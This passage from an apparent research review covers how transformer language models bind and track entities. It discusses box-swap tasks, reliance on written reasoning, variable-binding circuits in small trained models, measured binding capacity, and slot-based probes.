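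A model that had updated the whole scene would just look up Box T and find the rabbit. At readout, it has to work backwards. Box T got its contents from Box S in the second swap, and Box S had got them from Box R in the first, so the model needs the object that was originally in Box R. In terms of IDs:

ρ₁(ρ₂(3)) = ρ₁(2) = 1, the rabbit

Applying the swaps in the order of the text gives the wrong answer:

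ρ₂(ρ₁(3)) = ρ₂(3) = 2, the sock

The model can identify the first swap as relevant to Box T only after processing the second, so gathering both swaps in parallel is not enough. Each further swap can add another conversion that depends on the previous one, and a single mistake makes the rest of the search follow the wrong box.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why such chains are hard for transformers. If each new state depends on the previous state and a new input, the model must compute it in a higher layer than the previous state, so a long enough chain uses up all the layers. A global update has the same problem, because it would also have to process the swaps one after another as the model reads.

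Grouping the changes reduces the computation needed. In the example, the two swaps combine into a single rule that sends R to S, S to T and T to R, which a model could work out before the question arrives. The model would then have a global record of the changes and still keep the original pairings, which falls between the two hypotheses. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) derives a minimum number of layers for following a chain of references. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the chain's length and is four for chains of up to 15 references. In experiments, transformers needed four layers to come close to a perfect score and five to solve the task consistently.

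### What written reasoning restores

Large models often fail at two swaps, even though they have many more layers than two swaps require. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested this with 50 series of swaps among three people, one of whom starts with an apple, one with a banana and one with nothing. They asked what one person held at each stage, with and without an instruction to reason in writing.

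| Swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, written reasoning | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, written reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Llama 3 70B handled one swap perfectly, but after three it did no better than always choosing the most common answer, which would score about 0.4. The model has 80 layers, so running out of layers cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the heads that redirect a search lie in too narrow a band of layers to be used twice. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, most of Oh and Demberg's position updaters are in layers 16 to 22, and the dereferencers that use their output are mostly in layers 21 to 32.

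GPT-4o was right at least 90 per cent of the time at every stage, with or without the instruction to reason. Its replies grew longer with the number of swaps, almost as strongly without the instruction as with it, so it was probably writing out the steps either way. Its accuracy therefore does not show that it tracked ten swaps internally.

Accuracy depends on the kind of change as well as the number of changes. In another of the tests by Rezaee and colleagues, switches turn lights on or off. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B was right 86 per cent of the time after four presses, but only 38 per cent after four swaps. Guessing is easier with two options than with three, but this accounts for only part of the gap. To find out whether a light is on, a model needs only the last press that affected it, whereas the result of a swap can depend on every earlier swap.

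Newer open models show the same limit. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 models sequences of swaps among four boxes and asked for the final contents of all four. Without written steps, the highest accuracy after two swaps was 0.58, from Qwen3 14B. After four or more, even the capable models scored at chance, about 0.04. When Qwen3 14B wrote down the full arrangement after each swap, it was almost always right, even after 24 swaps.

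Each written line lists the current pairings, so the next step requires only one swap. Xin confirmed that the models rely on these lists by replacing one with a wrong arrangement. The later steps and the answer followed the wrong arrangement 97 and 100 per cent of the time in the two versions of Qwen3 14B. Written steps therefore do what a global update would do internally, but an error in one step carries over into the answer.

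*PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems whose state changes in steps, found that a much stronger model also depends on reasoning before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell almost to the baseline when its internal reasoning was turned off. The model could still write long derivations in its reply, but it often asserted intermediate states without working them out, and the derivations did not improve its accuracy.

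### From a real swap to a supposed one

None of these studies tests a hypothetical swap, such as "Suppose the items of Box R and Box S were swapped. What would Box R contain?" What follows is an inference from the results on real swaps.

An update at readout would suit suppositions well because it leaves the original pairings intact. The model could apply the swap ρ to a question about the supposed case and skip it for a question about the real one. A global update would lose the real contents unless the model kept a second record of the scene. With an update at readout, the model would still have to mark the swap as belonging only to the supposition. Without that mark, it could make binding errors by applying the swap to a question about the real boxes or ignoring it in a question about the supposed ones.

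The closest direct evidence comes from Steele and colleagues, who studied supposed colours. They found that models reread a supposed value from the text when a question calls for it, rather than keeping it in a lasting store. This is consistent with models updating the binding at readout. But the sentences in the study state the supposed colour outright, whereas a sentence that supposes a swap gives only the change, so the model has to work out the result.

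Errors that models make with real changes may therefore also occur with supposed ones. If a remove tag applies to an object in every box, it may also apply to the object outside the supposition. A supposition with several steps ("suppose we swapped R and S, and then S and T") should be harder to follow without written reasoning than one with a single step. An experiment could test both predictions by giving a model the same boxes with either a real or a supposed change and asking about the actual and the supposed contents. It would also patch the heads that redirect the search.

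## How binding develops in transformers trained from scratch

Training a small model from scratch lets researchers study how it acquires a binding mechanism, whereas dissecting a finished model can reveal only which mechanism it uses. The researchers know all of its training data and can save copies of the model during training. Patching these copies shows when a mechanism begins to affect the answers and whether it replaces an earlier method. Training again on different data shows what the mechanism needs to develop.

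### Learning to follow assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs like this one:

```
d = 2
e = d
a = 5
b = a
f = e
c = b
#c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of c. Since c refers to b, b refers to a, and a is 5, the answer is 5. This chain has three steps, or hops. The lines about d, e and f are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments before the query, used 26 letters and ten digits, and had queries that took one to four hops to answer.

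The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, and it learned only from 450,000 of these programs. In earlier versions of the task, with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models could answer without tracking the variables, for example by picking the number at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made long distractor chains common.

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy at the end | How the model answers |
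|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | about 12% | With a digit, but no method for choosing it |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly with the number in line 1 or line 2 |
| 3 | up to 105,400 | over 99.9% | By following the chain |

The paper's text dates the third phase from step 34,000, while its graphs mark the transition at 14,000.

The shortcut in the second phase works well because a long chain needs many lines, so the number it traces back to tends to come early. The model was right over 90 per cent of the time when the answer was in line 1, and about 65 per cent when it was in line 2. It did worst on one-hop programs, where the number can be in any line.

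Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases at similar times. In another run, Wu and colleagues withheld a tenth of the combinations of variable and number from training. The model learned just as well, so it had not simply memorised the combinations.

### One chain through the layers

To trace a value, Wu and colleagues patched in states from a source program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, such as a = 7 instead of a = 5. A state that makes the model answer 7 must carry the value. In a three-hop program like the example, the value takes roughly this path:

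1. Up to about layer 6, it is at the "5" in a = 5.
2. In layers 6 and 7, attention heads copy it to the "a" in b = a.
3. In layers 7 to 9, further heads copy it to the "b" in c = b.
4. By layer 10, it has reached the "c" in the question.
5. In layer 11, three heads move it to the final colon, where the model gives its answer.

One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third hops, so the model seems to reuse an operation instead of learning a separate one for each chain length.

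The state at "b = a" cannot depend on a question that comes later, so the model must compute the value of b as it reads, before the input shows whether that value is needed. Large models seem to handle box swaps differently, applying the change only when a question requires it.

The tracing is incomplete for the longest chains. In four-hop programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment, although the model still answered correctly. The model also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, far longer than those in its training, as long as the answer was not in the first two lines. Its twelve layers are too few to copy a value along a 13-hop chain one assignment at a time, so it must have used another method. If these programs kept their usual length, only three assignments lay outside a 13-hop chain, and the model could always have answered correctly by picking the number at the end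 of the longest chain. High accuracy on these programs is therefore weak evidence that the model follows chains of any length.

### The shortcut in the finished model

The path above applies only when the answer is not in line 1. If the answer is in line 1 and the chain has two or more hops, the number takes a shortcut in the earliest layers, going almost directly from line 1 to the final colon. From the second phase to the end of training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80 per cent of these programs. The shortcut for line 2 faded during training.

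The general method thus developed on top of the line-1 shortcut. The model apparently still copies the first number to the colon, and later overrides it if the chain leads elsewhere. This differs from the usual account of "grokking", a sudden improvement in which a model is thought to replace a superficial method with a general one.

The surviving shortcut also causes errors. Wu and colleagues tested the finished model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high at every length when the answer was in line 2 or later, but when it was in line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. So a model with a working binding mechanism can still give wrong answers because an older method interferes, even if its accuracy is near perfect on programs of the usual length.

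### The residual stream as memory

Wu and colleagues argue that the model uses its residual stream in a similar way to a computer's memory, which stores a variable's value at an address and uses that address to retrieve it. In the states at the right-hand side of each assignment, they found 10 directions that best predicted the number and 26 that best predicted the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the part of the state along the number directions between programs changed the answer as predicted 92.17 per cent of the time. Swapping only the part along the name directions did so 87.08 per cent of the time.

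The state at "5" in a = 5 therefore holds both the name "a" and the value 5. In lookback terms, the name is an address and the value is the payload. When the model reads b = a, the "a" on the right can serve as a pointer to that address.

This memory is more limited than a computer's. A later line cannot overwrite an earlier state, and no variable in the paper's example programs receives a second value, so those programs do not test rebinding. The model also does not seem to gather all the values in one place. Probes at the end of each line identified the values of assigned variables at most 30.87 per cent of the time, and the complete set only 8.90 per cent of the time.

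Wu and colleagues' probes may have done poorly because each value stays at its own assignment, so no single state contains them all. This explanation is more likely than their conclusion that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, because the model has no information about which bindings those are until it reaches the question.

### Combining binding with arithmetic

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied how a model combines binding with another skill. Their texts assign numbers to variables and then ask for a sum, as in "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", where the answer is 36. The numbers run from 0 to 58 and the addition is modular, which means that it starts again from 0 after 58. For example, 47 + 19 gives 7. The model has only two layers with one attention head each, and works as follows:

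1. In layer 1, the state at each assigned number receives the name of its variable, while the state at the final equals sign receives the two items to be added.
2. In layer 2, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose variable names match.
3. The multilayer perceptron in layer 2 adds the two numbers.

The adder receives almost the same input for "b+19" as for "17+19". When isolated and tested on every possible pair of numbers, it was right 99.94 per cent of the time. The model therefore needs only one addition mechanism, whether the text gives a number directly or through a variable.

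This separation lets the model handle unfamiliar combinations. The researchers withheld about 30 per cent of number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was withheld, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The trained model answered 99.4 per cent of these sums correctly. The researchers also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum during training, and the model scored 99.6 per cent when tested with those variables in those positions.

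The model learned to add written numbers in about 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when layer 2 began to match names reliably. But the model kept failing when b came second in the sum, an arrangement missing from its training data, until roughly steps 14,500 to 16,000. In a second training run, the arrangement it learned late was k in first place. A model can thus have a working binding mechanism that fails for one particular name.

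In experiments that varied the training data, the model had to see about a quarter of all number pairs to add the rest correctly. To handle sums of two variables, it needed about one text with two variables for every five with no variables.

Exoo and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the matching in layer 2 can arise. In a simplified model, one training step on texts with a single variable adds approximately the following term to the matrix that scores queries against keys:

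Σ *u*ᵥ(*u*ᵥ + *p*)ᵀ

The sum runs over the variables, where *u*ᵥ is the copied name of variable *v* and *p* marks the position of the equals sign. If these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the term adds 2 to the score of a number whose variable matches the one in the sum, and 1 to the score of any other assigned number. Attention therefore shifts towards the correct number.

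The proof assumes that the model can already add and that layer 1 already copies the names, so it cannot explain why the model learns addition first. It does suggest that a working adder helps train the lookup. The proof also requires small initial outputs, a specially chosen step size, and many more numbers and text positions than variables. The experiment does not clearly meet the last condition, because it had 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 variables.

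### A proposed reason for the delay

Both models learned something simpler before they learned binding. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose that frequent local patterns, such as punctuation in code, delay binding. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Zhao and Du argue that the gradients for punctuation are initially so large that those for variables have little effect.

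Their main theorem concerns attention. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to a punctuation token with score *s*ₚ, although the token it needs has the lower score *s*ᵣ. The gradient that would raise the right token's score is then at most proportional to

exp(−(*s*ₚ − *s*ᵣ))

With a difference of 5, this is about 0.007. The head receives little signal to correct its attention because it barely attends to the right token. This follows from the softmax if one token dominates and the gradients from later layers are bounded. The theorem does not show that heads get stuck on punctuation during training.

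Zhao and Du tested the idea on small transformers with three or four layers, using programs such as "LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1". Attention did go mainly to punctuation at first. Blocking the gradients for punctuation or removing the punctuation made the model learn sooner, while adding noise to the gradients for variables slowed it down. Blocking the gradients is the most informative of these tests, because noise would probably slow learning on any theory and removing punctuation also shortens the text. The reported results come from a single random starting point.

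The paper also examines seven copies of Pythia-160M, a model trained on ordinary text, saved at different points in training. A measure of how well the training signal matched an ideal binding operation began near zero, spiked at step 5,000, and rose steadily from step 20,000. However, the paper defines this measure in two ways, once using the gradients and once using the weights. Seven copies of one model are also too few to establish a sudden transition.

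The paper also claims that models represent a variable's identity in a separate subspace, a small set of directions within the state. Zhao and Du ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,000 random programs with 26 variables and recorded its states wherever a variable appeared. They trained a probe to predict the variable's name, kept the 30 dimensions the probe relied on most, and plotted the states in two dimensions. The states formed a distinct cluster for each variable name.

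This is weak evidence for a binding subspace. The researchers chose the dimensions because they distinguished the letters, so some clustering was expected. They also recorded each state at the letter itself, so the state could encode the letter without linking it to a value. Wu and colleagues avoided both problems by finding the variable's name at a different token and swapping it.

Zhao and Du's better evidence on large models comes from disabling eight attention heads that link the use of a variable to its definition. Zhao and Du hid a variable name in real Python code and asked models to fill it in. Disabling the eight heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.5 to 26.5 per cent, while disabling eight random heads lowered it to 29.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 85.3 per cent without the eight heads, and to 88.2 per cent without eight random ones. The heads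 contribute to the task, but both models keep most of their ability without them.

### When training leaves only a shortcut

A model does not always progress from a shortcut to a general method. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle") and assign an item to each. The model had to identify which item went with red. It was always right with up to eight shapes, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 per cent with more.

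Patching showed that the model relied almost entirely on position. It identified "red" and the circle as both being first in the list, without explicitly storing that the circle was red. The researchers then continued training with pictures of the shapes in place of the written list, and later mixed text back in. The model switched mainly to the lexical mechanism, which matches the words themselves, and kept using it on text. No version was trained on more than eight shapes.

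| Training | Accuracy on text with more than eight shapes (%) |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2 |
| Text with filler tokens | 57.5 |
| Text and pictures | 69.5 |
| Text and pictures, with filler tokens | 83.6 |

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures discourage the shortcut because a shape can appear anywhere in them. Filler tokens also make positions less regular but helped less than pictures. Different random starting points and image encoders led to different versions of the lexical method, so the data did not fully determine the mechanism.

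Learning to bind familiar symbols also does not guarantee success with new ones. Wu and colleagues withheld combinations of letters and digits from training, but the training data still included every individual letter and digit. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues prove in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that transformers can learn to classify patterns of symbols they have never seen, but need extremely large amounts of training data. They can fail completely at tasks where the answer depends on the symbols themselves.

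### What carries over to large models

Some findings are supported by evidence from both small models trained on one task and large models trained on ordinary text, but others have been established only in small models.

| Finding | Evidence from small models | Evidence from large models |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrieves values by matching labels | Patching | Patching |
| Models can use both position and words | Patching | Patching |
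| No single state holds a readable record of all bindings | Probes | Probes |
| Variable names have their own part of the state | Patching | A probe and a plot |
| An early shortcut survives in the final mechanism | Patching throughout training | None in these studies |
| Binding develops after addition | Copies saved during training | None in these studies |

The closest comparison is the balance between positional and lexical retrieval. *Mixing Mechanisms* found both in large models, and Buzeta and colleagues used its method on Qwen models with and without image training. The ratio of lexical to positional retrieval was higher in the image version of each model, at 2.46 versus 1.82 for Qwen 3, 1.50 versus 1.38 for Qwen 2, and 1.28 versus 1.22 for Qwen 2.5. The direction matches the small experiment, but the image versions also had more training overall, which could have contributed to the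 difference.

The order of development is much less certain to carry over to large models. A small model trained on a single task has one obvious shortcut, and its accuracy can jump when it learns a better method. Ordinary text presents many kinds of binding at once, so a large model could learn them at different times and show no clear phases. Its reliance on position could be left over from an early shortcut, or it could persist because position is often useful. Patching checkpoints from throughout a large model's training would help decide between these explanations.

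### The dispute over symbols

Some researchers see learned binding as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge that neural networks either lack structure or merely implement a classical symbol system. In a talk at the Australian National University, Millière, who co-wrote the program study, argued that attention gives networks a third option, a "fuzzy" form of variable binding that they learn from data. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models develop a form of symbol processing in training, but adds that this supports the old claim that abstract thought requires symbol processing of some kind.

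Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that the dispute was always about why any mind that understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", not about whether a network could behave systematically. A network that happened to handle both sentences would not, by itself, explain why the two abilities always occur together in minds.

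Goodale and Mascarenhas also show how narrow success on a trained task can be. They retested a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented as meeting the challenge. Its task was to learn invented words from a few examples, including words for rules such as "repeat three times". Of 100 new test phrases, it got 51 right for every choice of words and colours, and 25 wrong for every choice. Its training had included only rules that produced two to eight symbols, and it could not learn to repeat a symbol nine times or just once. When they left rules that produced four symbols out of training, the model could not reliably learn those rules.

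They did not test Wu and colleagues' model, but the experiments on binding support part of their objection. The same type of network can learn either to follow assignments or to use a shortcut, depending on its training data, so the architecture alone does not explain why a model binds systematically. The combination of architecture, data and training could still explain it, which is close to Millière's view. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even a network that implements symbols exactly can differ from a classical system in important ways, such as being easier to train from data and more robust to some kinds of noise.

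Wu and colleagues' result refutes the stronger claim that a network without built-in variables cannot learn variable binding. But their model answers only one kind of question about 26 letters and ten digits, and it often fails on short programs that give the answer in the first line, so the result does not establish a general ability to bind variables.

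## How many bindings a model can hold and use

A binding mechanism that works for five pairs may fail for fifty. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall falls as a list of pairs grows. They gave each model a list of *K* entities, each with its own task, and asked for the task of one entity picked at random. The tasks came from a set of 25 single tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the correct task's token scored higher than the other 24. No pair changed after it was stated, so the experiment tests recall, not rebinding.

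Some models are unreliable even with a single pair, so Ravulapalli and Chadha compared each model with its own starting point:

retained recall = (recall with *K* pairs − chance) / (recall with one pair − chance)

Chance accuracy is 4 per cent. The measure of capacity, K50, is the number of pairs at which retained recall falls to one half. For example, a model that recalls a single pair 96 per cent of the time reaches K50 when its accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

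### Size and training recipe

Among 11 models with at most 3 billion weights, capacity grew with size roughly as follows, where *N* is the number of weights and *c* is a constant:

K50 = *c* · *N*^0.82

Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies K50 by about 1.8. The fit has an R² of 0.73, so factors other than size account for about a quarter of the variation. The models come from only four families, and the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.25. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the pattern after collecting the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

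A coarser measure, available for a wider set of 29 models with up to 12 billion weights, was the shortest tested list length at which retained recall fell below one half. The training recipe (a model's data, architecture and training method) seemed to affect this threshold more than size did. The median threshold was 3 pairs for recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the older Pythia family, it stayed between 3 and 6 across models from 410 million to 12 billion weights. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion weights to at least 24 at 3 billion, then dropped to 16 at 7 billion.

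The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only three of the 11 models behind the K50 formula have newer recipes, too few to detect an effect of recipe. The wider set includes larger models, but it could not record a threshold above 24.

The two tests also give different numbers for the same model. OPT-1.3B has a threshold of 10 in the wider set but a K50 of 38. The GPT-2 models have a threshold of 3 in the wider set, but in the other test they could not recall one pair reliably enough to be included in the results. Each measure can therefore rank models on its own test, but neither shows how many bindings a model can hold in general. Longer lists also contain more text, so part of the decline may be due to length.

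### Why the midpoint says little about reliable recall

Being right half the time is no use to someone who relies on the answers. How many pairs a model can recall almost perfectly depends on how steeply its recall falls as well as on where the midpoint lies. If β is the steepness of the fitted curve, the number of pairs at which a share *q* of the model's recall remains is

K*q* = K50 · ((1 − *q*) / *q*)^(1/β)

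In the models that Ravulapalli and Chadha measured, β ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. Two invented models within that range show how much this can matter:

| | K50 | Steepness β | Pairs with 90% of recall retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Model B | 60 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

Model B has three times the capacity at the midpoint but less at the stricter standard. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not observe such a reversal, but the models with higher K50 tended to have more gradual curves, which make one possible.

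Retained recall also doesn't show how often a model recalls a single pair. A model that does so 92 per cent of the time cannot meet a 95 per cent standard, whatever its K50. Many tasks need several pairs at once. If an action depends on ten pairs and the model recalls each with 95 per cent probability, the probability that it recalls all ten could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, and would be about 60 per cent if the errors were independent.

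Unrelated text between the list and the question lowers recall further. With eight pairs and no filler, eight of the models recalled between 27 and 96 per cent. After 256 tokens of filler, none of them recalled more than 31 per cent. These are small models, and those with the highest recall without filler did not consistently retain the most after it.

### The cost of learning more pairs

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers, with 1.3 to 5 million weights, on the recall task from scratch. The median number of training steps before a model learned the task grew as a power of the number of pairs. Two separate implementations gave these fits:

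steps ≈ 766 · *K*^2.58

steps ≈ 667 · *K*^2.12

Doubling the number of pairs thus requires about six times as many steps in the first implementation and about four times as many in the second. The second exponent depends heavily on the result for eight pairs, which comes from just two runs. Without that result, the exponent drops to 1.7. Both fits exclude runs that never learned the task. Including them could only increase the median times, but could make the growth look faster or slower.

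One of these tiny models handled about 3.7 pairs, although the K50 formula predicts only 0.14 for a model of its size. A K50 below one pair makes no sense by definition, so the comparison mainly shows that the formula doesn't extend to such small models. The training times also don't show how much extra training would raise a large language model's K50.

### Information that the model holds but does not use

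A recall curve cannot show why a model gives the wrong task. Suppose it keeps the right pair with probability *s*, finds a pair that it has kept with probability *a*, and otherwise guesses with a success rate of *b*. Then

recall = *b* + (1 − *b*) · *s* · *a*

If *s* · *a* is one half, the model may have lost half the pairs, or it may have kept them all and failed to find half of them. Probes on wrong answers can help tell these apart.

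In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey found a clear case of a model holding information that it does not use for some questions. They gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters, each implying one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, and tried to read the traits from the model's states at the full stops. The state at the end of Bob's description might contain Alice's trait as well as his, but in a different form than in her own description. An ordinary probe, which looks for each trait along a single direction, could miss Alice's trait there.

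They therefore built a probe out of several classifiers, which they call slots. For each character, a separate component decides how much weight to give each slot at a given position. The prediction for character *e* at position *t* is

softmax(Σ α(*e*, *t*, *k*) · *z*(*k*, *t*))

Here *z*(*k*, *t*) is the set of scores that slot *k* gives to the 15 traits, α is the weight of that slot, and the sum runs over the slots. Training sets the scores and weights together, without specifying what each slot is for.

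The probe identified 29.7 per cent of traits with one slot, 47.0 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four, averaged over all characters and positions. Guessing would identify about 7 per cent. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before. These two slots read from largely unrelated directions in the model's state. The probe was almost always right about the current character and often right about the previous one, but it did much worse on earlier characters, except for the first in the list.

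Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model uses the previous-character information for, with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool."

- **Who came after Alice?** Patching the states at the sentence after Alice's changed the answer, so the model appears to find Bob partly by looking for a sentence whose previous character is Alice.
- **Do any neighbours have opposite traits?** Altering Bob's state, so that the previous character seemed to be his opposite, made the model more likely to report a conflict.
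- **Is anyone tall?** Patching Alice's sentence changed the answer, but patching the copy of her trait in Bob's sentence had almost no effect.
- **What is the tall character called?** Again, only the patch to the character's own sentence mattered.

The third result is especially informative because one tall character anywhere in the list should be enough for a "yes". The model therefore uses the copy in Bob's sentence to compare neighbours, but not to answer questions about a single character. These interventions all used one model, though the probe also found separate slots in Llama-3.3-70B and a much smaller Qwen model.

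### Two pairings on one word

Usually the model can do without the copy, since each character has a sentence of their own. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences where this is not so, and tested models on texts like this one:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

Bob prepares drinks. To work this out, a model has to link "food" both to Alice as the person who prepares it and to Bob as the person who consumes it. Neither link can be complete before the model reaches "food". If the model simply added labels for the people and the verbs to each object, the result would be

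food + Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks + Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

Both objects carry the same four labels, so a search for "Bob" and "prepares" would match them equally well. The same loss of pairing occurs when a model adds a whole scene into a single vector.

The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply ("Bob is the one who prepares") and checked the next word, so the model could not reason in writing first. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also made regular mistakes, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A score of 75 per cent would not count as success, because a model could reach it by storing one pairing for each object and guessing the other.

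Two controls suggest that the double pairing causes the difficulty. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each pairing can attach to a different name.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways in which the successful models might handle the sentence. They might merge each person and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares". They might put the two pairings in separate slots on the same word. Or they might avoid the problem by storing one pairing at "food" and the other at the full stop. Researchers outside the companies can't patch Claude or Gemini to find out, so they would need an open model that can handle the sentence. A model that reasons in writing can use a simpler method, which is to first rewrite the sentence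 as two.

### From the box task to natural stories

The standard behavioural test of entity tracking comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Its texts describe seven boxes and up to 12 changes to their contents. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box in question and no others. Researchers later used these texts to study rebinding.

Kim and Schuster designed the task after re-examining an earlier study in which a probe had seemed to read the states of entities with about 75 per cent accuracy. In most of the study's cases, either nothing had changed or a single instruction, such as draining a beaker, was enough to reveal the answer. On the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3.1 per cent of the time. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately for each number of changes to the box being asked about.

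GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. GPT-3.5 did better, giving the exact contents more than a quarter of the time even after seven changes. The GPT-3.5 models were trained on a lot of computer code, and all of them beat the GPT-3 models, whether or not they were also trained on human feedback. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the test to open models. According to Ravulapalli and Chadha, its comparisons of matched models support the idea that training on code helps, but show no consistent benefit from alignment training.

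According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, the newer open model Llama 3.1 70B performs well even on texts that describe several changes to the contents of boxes.

Ordinary prose seems easier for models. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave models and people short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where an object ended up. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right. People averaged 75 per cent when they had to name the place and 79 per cent when they chose between two options. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched them on the two-option questions. But people had limited time to read and answer, whereas a model can attend to the whole story while answering. The stories also have at most four objects, so a small model that does well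 on them may still fail with a longer list.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest models that Bogdan and Lindsey name date from late 2025, and the K50 measurements cover only models with up to 3 billion weights. For later models, the best evidence comes from tests in which values change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on texts of up to tens of thousands of tokens.

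| Kind of assignment | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | x = 4 | Strong |
| Overwritten value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Strong |
| Value that depends on itself | x = x + 5 | Falls to chance in long texts |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | Falls to chance in long texts |

Performance fell to chance when the texts reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This fits the earlier finding that swaps are harder than changes where only the latest one matters.

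In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) more directly separated the ability to hold pairs from the ability to follow changes to them. They gave two slightly older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 places. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the final contents. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, but the length limit cut off nine of its replies. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the text simply listed the final contents. Sixteen pairs were therefore well within their capacity, and their errors arose in working out which pairs were current.

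Higher scores do not show that binding itself has improved, because changing the instructions can also raise them. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on keeping score for three people through three to seven gains, losses and transfers. The models averaged 31.7 per cent with almost no room for written steps, and 88.0 per cent when the instructions called for written steps and allowed a longer reply. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 correct answers out of 60 to 52 when the researchers reworded the instructions but kept the same problems and length limit, even though its binding mechanism had not changed.

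A newer model could likewise do better because it follows instructions better, reasons more before it answers, or stores or retrieves pairs more reliably. A model can also reach right answers through a poor mechanism, as happened with the remove tags in the original box task.

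## Whether binding errors explain confabulation

If a model reads "Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie" and reports that Ann loves jam, mixing up the two people is the obvious explanation. But the model may also have lost both pairings and guessed, or followed an association between Ann and jam from its training. Three tests help to establish that a binding error caused a false answer:

1. The wrong answer belongs to something else in the text, such as another person or an earlier time.
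2. The model's internal state shows where the pairing failed.
3. Repairing the pairing repairs the answer.

Passing the first test alone is weak evidence, because a model that guesses between the only two foods in the text will give Ann the wrong one half the time, and the wrong one is always Pete's. Passing the third test is much stronger evidence, provided that the repair changes the pairing and does not give the model the answer in some other way.

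### Wrong answers when the text contains the right one

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim and colleagues studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which the prompt fully determines the answer but the model gives a different one. For example, a model asked to count the letter r in "strawberry" counts correctly in writing, but when the written working is long, its final answer is 6 or 8 instead of 3, apparently because it reports a different running total.

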